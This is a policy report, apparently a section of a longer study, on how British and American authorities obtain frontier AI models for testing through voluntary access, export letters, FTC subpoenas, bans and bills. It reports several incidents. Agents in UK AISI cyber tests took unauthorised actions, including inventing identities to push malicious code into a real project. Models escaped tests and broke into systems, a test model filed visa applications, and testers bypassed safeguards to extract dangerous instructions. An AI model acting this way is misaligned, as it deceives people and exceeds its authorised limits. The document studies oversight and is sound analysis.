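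It is unclear how many models went through the framework in the autumn, or whether the White House has revised it. US agencies were reviewing new models in September, when the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to them. The administration has not explained whether it interrupted access under the framework. If it did, the US voluntary testing framework also determined what an allied government could test during those 17 days.

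### How UK AISI gets its models

AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The list eWeek reported did not include Microsoft or xAI, which have agreements with CAISI, or Meta. The minister may not have meant the list to be complete.

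A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the same model with stronger safeguards) before their release. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of the debate. Without early access, officials would have had to prepare that advice after attackers could already use the models.

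A peer drew a different lesson from the same test, saying that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not address the finding. The finding alone doesn't show that the release was reckless, since determined testers can often get past a model's safeguards and Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems. But if the institute had advised against the release, British law would not have required Anthropic to follow that advice.

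UK AISI can also arrange tests that an ordinary customer could not. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests on agents built with Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests. The tests were meant to measure the most the models could do, so the results are less informative about what ordinary users could get from them.

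In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. According to Nolan, its researchers still did not fully understand why the agents had turned to real targets, and the institute was building new network controls and live monitoring.

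These incidents slightly weaken the case for deep access, because a government laboratory that removes a model's safeguards creates a risk. They also give developers a defensible reason to refuse such access. But the institute probably could not have learned that these agents would deceive strangers if it had tested only the filtered versions.

UK AISI regained access to new models after the September interruption. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers "and the US Government". Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that by early December the institute had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

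### Why developers agree

Developers get expert testing from these arrangements at little cost. Government evaluators have knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that companies can't get by hiring, and a company that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it before customers or journalists find it. UK AISI gives developers feedback on its tests. The minister in the Lords debate said the institute gets early access because developers respect it.

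Companies also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that a company that stays out of the American framework may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. Morrison Foerster says that taking part could help a company build credibility with national security agencies. A source who knew about the White House discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

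Developers also have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both models off the market, and the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Fear could explain why OpenAI and Google cooperated, though both already had agreements with CAISI and might have shared the models anyway.

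The threat of legislation also gives companies a reason to take part in voluntary testing. Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard that everyone is expected to meet, and a company that takes part can influence that standard. Taking part also gives ministers a reason not to legislate, because a law that requires developers to share their models looks unnecessary if every important developer already does so.

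### Why a foreign laboratory might decline

These motives are much weaker for a laboratory in China, which has little prospect of American government contracts and so less reason to seek Washington's goodwill. The source who spoke to Axios about "good graces" added, "China doesn't care about that."

Expert testing would also have greater drawbacks for a Chinese laboratory than for OpenAI. The laboratory would have to give an unreleased model to a government that regards China as a rival. CAISI's mandate includes searching the systems of foreign adversaries for backdoors, and NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to help the government understand international competition in AI. A Chinese company that signed one would be helping the US government measure China's progress. If CAISI found a flaw, the company could not be sure of hearing about it before the American public did.

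It might also need permission from Beijing, since Article 36 of China's Data Security Law restricts giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies. CAISI is not a law enforcement body in the ordinary sense, so the Article may not apply, but a cautious company would probably ask. Ropes & Gray expect the same difficulty in other countries, including US allies, because a developer's own government may have sovereignty and national security concerns about submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency for classified tests.

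The fear of harsher rules gives a Chinese developer little reason to cooperate either. American officials worry about Chinese models partly because of where they come from, and in early August the administration was complaining that Chinese laboratories had copied American models through distillation. A good result in a cyber test would ease neither concern. The developer can also publish its weights without permission, and CAISI will probably test them then, so signing an agreement would mainly make that testing happen sooner.

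An agreement might still make sense for a Chinese developer that wanted customers in Europe or Britain. UK AISI is not an intelligence agency, and a record of cooperation with it could reassure a bank's lawyers. But the institute doesn't certify that models are safe, so the developer could not present a test as official approval. British customers might not be worth the trouble an agreement would cause the developer in China.

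Being foreign does not in itself prevent a developer from agreeing to testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, have given UK AISI some of the deepest access any government has had. The US government, a close British ally, normally accepts this arrangement, but the access stopped when it objected in September.

### The defence of voluntary access

British ministers argue that the voluntary approach has given the country access to the most advanced models before release, which laws have not given any other country. In August 2026, Narayan called this access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Australia has copied the voluntary approach with its own institute.

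Much of this is true. CAISI and UK AISI were testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before the EU's rules for model providers began to apply. The AI Office was still struggling to obtain Mythos in the summer of 2026, after UK AISI had tested it. But "unique" overstates the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also given EU bodies access to some of their advanced models.

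Narayan gave a fuller defence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said that most British regulators check after release whether an AI product obeys the law, while UK AISI studies models and helps developers reduce risks before release. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system if they found a serious risk during development. Narayan could point only to the legal conditions for automated decisions about people, which do not cover weapons or hacking.

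His answer showed the main weakness of the voluntary approach, which is that the people who see a dangerous model early have no power to stop it, and officials with that power usually see it late. UK AISI does speak to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Narayan hoped this would help Ofcom act earlier. But Ofcom enforces online safety law, which it couldn't use to delay a model for being good at finding flaws in power stations.

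The Ada Lovelace Institute made the same criticism in July 2026. According to MLex's summary of its report, the institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. The institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, adding that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when the government's safety assessment differs from its own.

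### Britain's long-promised law

Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no bill followed. In October 2025 a peer asked whether UK AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, the Information Commissioner would deal with an AI product that misused personal data, for example, but no one would regulate the model itself.

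Westminster Brief reports that by January 2026 a speaker in Parliament was complaining that the government had stalled on its promise and that the session was nearly over with no policy in sight. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, an opinion article, describes a written question that asked for the date of a consultation on regulating frontier AI, but the department's reply gave no date. The article calls for a law to put UK AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers.

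The King's Speech in May 2026, which lists the government's planned laws, included a "regulating for growth" bill that would let companies try out new products under relaxed rules. In a Lords debate on 4 June, the government still held that most AI should be regulated where people use it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a bill might help a hospital test a new diagnostic tool, but it would not help UK AISI obtain a model from a developer that refused to provide it.

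Ministers became more open to legislation over the summer, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from their tests. Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider a law requiring testing before release if that proved to be the right way to protect the public. In September the government refused to support a private member's bill from the MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also advised developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to stop them.

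A few days later, the government made its one concrete proposal, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and energy companies from cyber-attacks. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and sanction it if it refused.

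Smith opposes the clause and reads it broadly. Even on that reading, it would usually apply to a developer only after an essential service had started using one of its models, which is too late to test that model before its first release. It could matter more for the developer's next model, if ministers argued that a critical supplier must let them test new versions. It might also give Britain some authority over Chinese developers whose open-weight models run in British infrastructure, although Britain would find it as hard as the EU would to collect a penalty from them.

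It is unclear whether the clause has become law. About a month after the government tabled it, the Commons committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and no statutory power to obtain models.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general testing duty on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that no single country could pass such a law alone. Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports that officials worried more specifically that UK AISI might lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds resisted pressure from inside the state as well as outside it. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

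Reynolds fears that British businesses could lose the use of a model if its developer decided not to sell it in Britain. The officials fear that UK AISI could lose early access even if the model went on sale as usual.

According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The difference is only four percentage points even though the EU has a binding AI law and Britain doesn't, so a British law looks unlikely to cause a general withdrawal. But the EU is a bigger market and can demand more of developers before they leave, so a British law might have a larger effect than the EU's did.

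The concern that UK AISI would lose early access is harder to dismiss. A developer that had to submit its models might send only what the law required and stop volunteering anything else, such as versions without safeguards, early checkpoints and conversations between engineers. Its lawyers would review every answer first. Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping UK AISI separate from the regulator, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a dedicated body might allow. It could also use compulsion only against developers that refused a voluntary test.

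Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the legal power, because the EU's AI Act already does this for the EU market. Reynolds is also right that the United States can penalise Britain for such a law, since it has already shown it can interrupt UK AISI's access. Byrne's committee is now collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. If the United States joined such a convention, a developer would have less reason to single out Britain, but nothing public suggests that Washington intends to join.

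## What the United States can compel, and what pending bills would add

No American statute lets a federal agency order a developer to hand over a model for testing. CAISI tests models with their developers' agreement, and President Trump's June 2026 order kept the review of new models voluntary. But federal agencies have strong powers over exports, consumer fraud, defence production and foreign technology, and in 2026 officials used several of them on AI developers. These powers let agencies take a model off the market or make a company produce its files. They do not include a right to test models, though Anthropic promised a good deal of testing while the Commerce Department was blocking its newest models.

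### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of its new model, on general sale. It supplied the other version, Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack. American officials, UK AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release.

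On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment reaching particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of two models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

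Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that a report by Amazon researchers had triggered his letter. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Lutnick's letter blocked access to a capability that foreign users could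 still get from a Chinese company.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control arm. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

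### What the letter produced

Export law did not oblige Anthropic to submit anything for testing, but the company agreed to several measures while its models were blocked. It trained a new filter that stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

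Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to any future model that advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It promised to assign engineers to work beside the government's evaluators and to supply computing power for their research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

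The letter led to a test, and probably to more tests later. But the department got them by bargaining over a blocked product, and it had given up that leverage by the time the promises mattered. Anthropic described the promises as commitments but did not say whether officials could enforce them.

The episode gives other developers reasons both to cooperate and to hold back. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. That is an incentive to submit models. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release and lost it three days later. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. A developer could conclude that anything it shows CAISI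 may be used to support a licence requirement.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

In an ordinary export, a company ships a machine abroad or emails someone a blueprint. When a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay where they are and only an answer crosses the border. Lawyers doubt that this is an export, and the letter's authority depends on its being one.

Lutnick cited two grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

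The regulation fits the letter badly because it concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China, while the letter also covers users such as a Canadian law firm. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had previously used these grounds for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The 2018 Act does not have the same list of countries, so the government could rely on the Act alone. It would still have to show that the model is a controlled item and that giving access to it is an export.

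The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, so no existing category covered Fable.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Its regulations do treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

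The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to the model can distil it, and so obtain much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet export rules still exclude that version from deemed exports.

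Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that a model's individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to make a controlled item. Because the answer reaches the user, this argument would solve the problem of release. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

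These arguments depend on whether "releasing" technology means only handing it over or also letting someone use its capabilities. No court is known to have decided this question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot.

### The government's defence

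The administration's factual case is stronger than its legal one. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record supports a fear that foreign intelligence services could use it. Fable had the same abilities behind filters, and someone had just found a way past one of those filters. Waiting for a full explanation might have given an attacker time to repeat the bypass.

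Kessler denied a suggestion in a *Wall Street Journal* report that BIS had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the bureau had relied on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The departments of State, Defense and Energy had not signed off, but he said is-informed letters, unlike licences, did not need their approval.

The criticism in Congress was mostly about method. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic had made a similar complaint on the day of the letter, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so recalling every model with a narrow flaw would stop all new releases.

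Because Anthropic faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public, it obeyed the letter within hours despite the legal doubt and argued afterwards. Any developer that needs American customers, staff or investors would face the same pressure, including Meta and xAI for their closed models. The power is poorly suited to open weights, because export rules generally exclude material that anyone can obtain. It is also poorly suited to Chinese models such as Kimi, whose developers supply them from outside the United States.

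### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel a company to provide documents, written information and testimony. It usually does this through a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. In November 2023 the FTC approved a resolution, valid for ten years, that makes it easier for staff to issue these demands in cases about AI.

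On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency had begun its investigation in the summer, after incidents in which unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

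If a company advertised that its model would not help anyone build a weapon, while its own tests showed otherwise, FTC staff could demand the existing test results as evidence of deception, and the company would have to produce them. The FTC would not be testing the model itself, however, and CAISI would not automatically see the results, because the law protects the confidentiality of what companies hand over.

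Consumer law also limits what the FTC can ask about. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. A model's hidden ability to design pathogens might meet that test if the model were on sale, but much less easily if the developer had never released it. The FTC would also have less to call deceptive if the company had made no claims about safety.

The FTC can demand information from American developers that rarely deal with outside testers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to provide information about their chatbots, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*. The FTC wanted to know how they measured, tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It could send a similar demand to DeepSeek, which has American users. But if a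 company ignores a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, and a court has little power over a company with no staff or property in the country.

### A reporting duty without a penalty

After Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, the White House announced its own reporting requirement. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had recently created, said every AI company must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the group's leaders as saying the process was "not optional". They did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

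The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It was building on an accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September and that he called "morally binding", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The duty to report covers only incidents, and no statute backs it. American companies may still comply, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the group's leaders and his agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic the day before the meeting. But the duty gives Chinese companies no reason to report anything.

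### The Biden-era reporting rule

The United States had come closer to a general reporting duty in 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Companies training very large models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later figure, and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

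BIS ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions. Critics said that a law about wartime supply did not authorise routine supervision of software companies. Supporters replied that the government had long used the same section of the Act to survey industries that matter to defence, and that it could not plan for a technology it knew nothing about.

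President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. Unlike any current federal law, the rule would have given officials a developer's own test results without a subpoena or suspicion of wrongdoing, but it would not have given them the model itself.

It would also have covered only American companies and people or firms in the United States, so Meta and xAI would have had to report but DeepSeek would not. A separate proposal from January 2024, aimed at foreign developers, would have required American cloud companies to check who their foreign customers were and report any that were training a powerful model on rented machines. Commerce had not finished that rule either when Biden left office. Officials would have learned who was training such a model only if the developer rented its computers from an American firm.

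### Bans on foreign technology

The government has more power over foreign products than over American ones, but its tools for foreign products work by excluding them from the market. The most flexible is the Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology and services (ICTS). It is based on an emergency that Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting American technology supply chains.

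In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority over foreign technology transactions to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has deep access to its users' computers, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. Kaspersky said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its software, but the department imposed the ban because verification could not remove the Russian government's power over the company.

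In its January 2025 rule on connected vehicles (cars with internet links), the Commerce Department instead defined a class of technology and banned it wherever a company under Chinese or Russian control had designed or supplied it. Commerce could follow either example with AI. It could name Moonshot, or define a class of Chinese models by what they can do, and then bar American firms from hosting the models or connecting to the developers' services.

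It can also demand information from the parties to a transaction it is reviewing. An American cloud company would have to answer, but a Chinese developer could refuse and accept the ban, which is the most severe measure available against it under the programme.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American exports without a licence. It does not legally restrict what Americans get from those organisations. Reports often describe a listing as a way to cut Americans off from a Chinese model, and fear of trouble might have that effect. Commerce added Z.ai to the List in January 2025, but Americans could still freely download GLM-5.2, which the company released more than a year later. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the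 attack because an American model had refused to help.

A listing could even reduce what testers learn. An American who wanted to send a listed company technical details of a flaw in its model might first have to ask a lawyer whether sending them would count as an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broader power to restrict business dealings with foreign companies after declaring a national emergency. But the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Freely published weights are at least arguably information, so a ban on paying Moonshot for its service would be easier to defend than a ban on downloading its weights.

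### What Washington considered and what it did

The administration discussed nearly all of these measures in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, Commerce considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. The White House also considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted light regulation blocked all of these proposals.

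The argument restarted in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The treasury secretary threatened sanctions, and others suggested emergency powers, warning letters from regulators and hostile hearings in Congress. A group of 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

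By December the results were modest:

| Tool | What it does to a Chinese developer | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain rules (ICTS) | Can stop American firms hosting its models or using its service | Officials dropped the 2025 draft |
| Entity List | Cuts it off from American chips and other exports | Z.ai is on the List; the administration held back from adding DeepSeek |
| Emergency powers | Can restrict payments and business dealings | Officials discussed them after Kimi K3 |
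| Procurement bans | Stop government bodies buying or using its products | The Pentagon and civilian agencies bar DeepSeek |
| Chip export rules | Make computing power harder to get | Commerce tightened them in November 2026 |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By July, BIS had gone longer without adding anyone to the list than at any time since 2008. As of mid-October, the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

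Procurement restrictions came faster because the government needs no new law to choose its own suppliers. The Pentagon had already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek when Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July to ask for a ban on more Chinese models that would apply to all federal contractors. In October the administration barred civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products, and China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the restrictions did substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

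Chip controls are meant to limit the models a developer can build next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand as well as chips it obtained directly. In November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. These restrictions may slow a Chinese laboratory down, but they don't give the US government any information about the models the laboratory has already built.

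### Turning a ban into a test

The government could use its power to exclude models as a way to inspect them, by making testing a condition of market entry. *Regulate, Don't Ban*, published in Just Security, proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cyber-attack, biological weapons and loss of control before it can enter the American market. China already screens chatbots before release, though mainly for political content, so Beijing would have weak grounds to object.

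For an open-weight model, the developer might not have to take part. An American cloud company that wanted to host Kimi K3 could submit the weights itself. Moonshot's licence requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to sign a separate agreement with it. The host would therefore have a contract under which it could ask Moonshot for documents, and the US government could require it to do so.

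The proposal has two weaknesses. People who download weights themselves do not go through a cloud company, and a model that failed the test would already be on their machines. A Chinese developer might also rather lose American corporate customers than help an American agency examine its work.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* starts from voluntary standards instead. NIST can't make its guidelines binding, but some have become compulsory when other bodies wrote them into contracts, as the Pentagon did with those on protecting sensitive information. The paper estimates that CAISI would need about $60 million a year to test regularly, six times its present budget.

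### The federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would give officials the most power of the pending bills. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so has the computers and classified knowledge that testing needs. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and hand over code, training data and weights if the department asked. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

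The bill covers models offered in interstate or foreign commerce, which would include those a Chinese company offers to American customers. The larger obstacle to coverage is the threshold of 10^26 operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's main training run. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A laboratory that relied on distillation could stay below it.

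Collecting the penalty would also be difficult. A developer that refused to comply would owe at least $100 million after 100 days. That is several times €15 million, the lowest that the EU's maximum fine can be, but a company with no American assets could ignore either sum. The bill places its duties on developers, and it is unclear whether an American firm that hosted a non-compliant model would also break the law. If it would, the bill could remove a foreign model from most American businesses.

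Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. It is unclear whether the board could demand a model that a developer refused to provide, and there would be the same difficulty collecting penalties from foreign developers.

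A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors to test models. It would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years, though they could still regulate its use. The trade might appeal to developers that dislike having 50 sets of rules. Opponents would lose the state laws immediately, before the federal system had hired its auditors.

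These bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No other American proposal goes as far towards letting officials see a model before its release.

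The plan's strongest parts depend on physical access. The United States cannot station an evaluator in a Beijing office without China's consent, and an American order to stop a training run has no force in a Chinese data centre. The plan could cover foreign developers only through market access or an international agreement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also delay American companies while Chinese ones carried on, which is a serious objection if the gap between them is only a few months. Supporters can answer that American laboratories are training the most dangerous models, so rules for them would still cover most of the immediate risk.

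David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. In July he had similarly accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. Anthropic stands to gain from some policies it favours, such as action against Chinese companies that distil American models. But it has also asked for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would have to spend money and time on those tests itself. It also supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, and did so on the same day that the government blocked Anthropic's own.

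### California and New York

States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both focus on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | What the state receives | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
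|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety plans and model reports, and summaries of risks from models in internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

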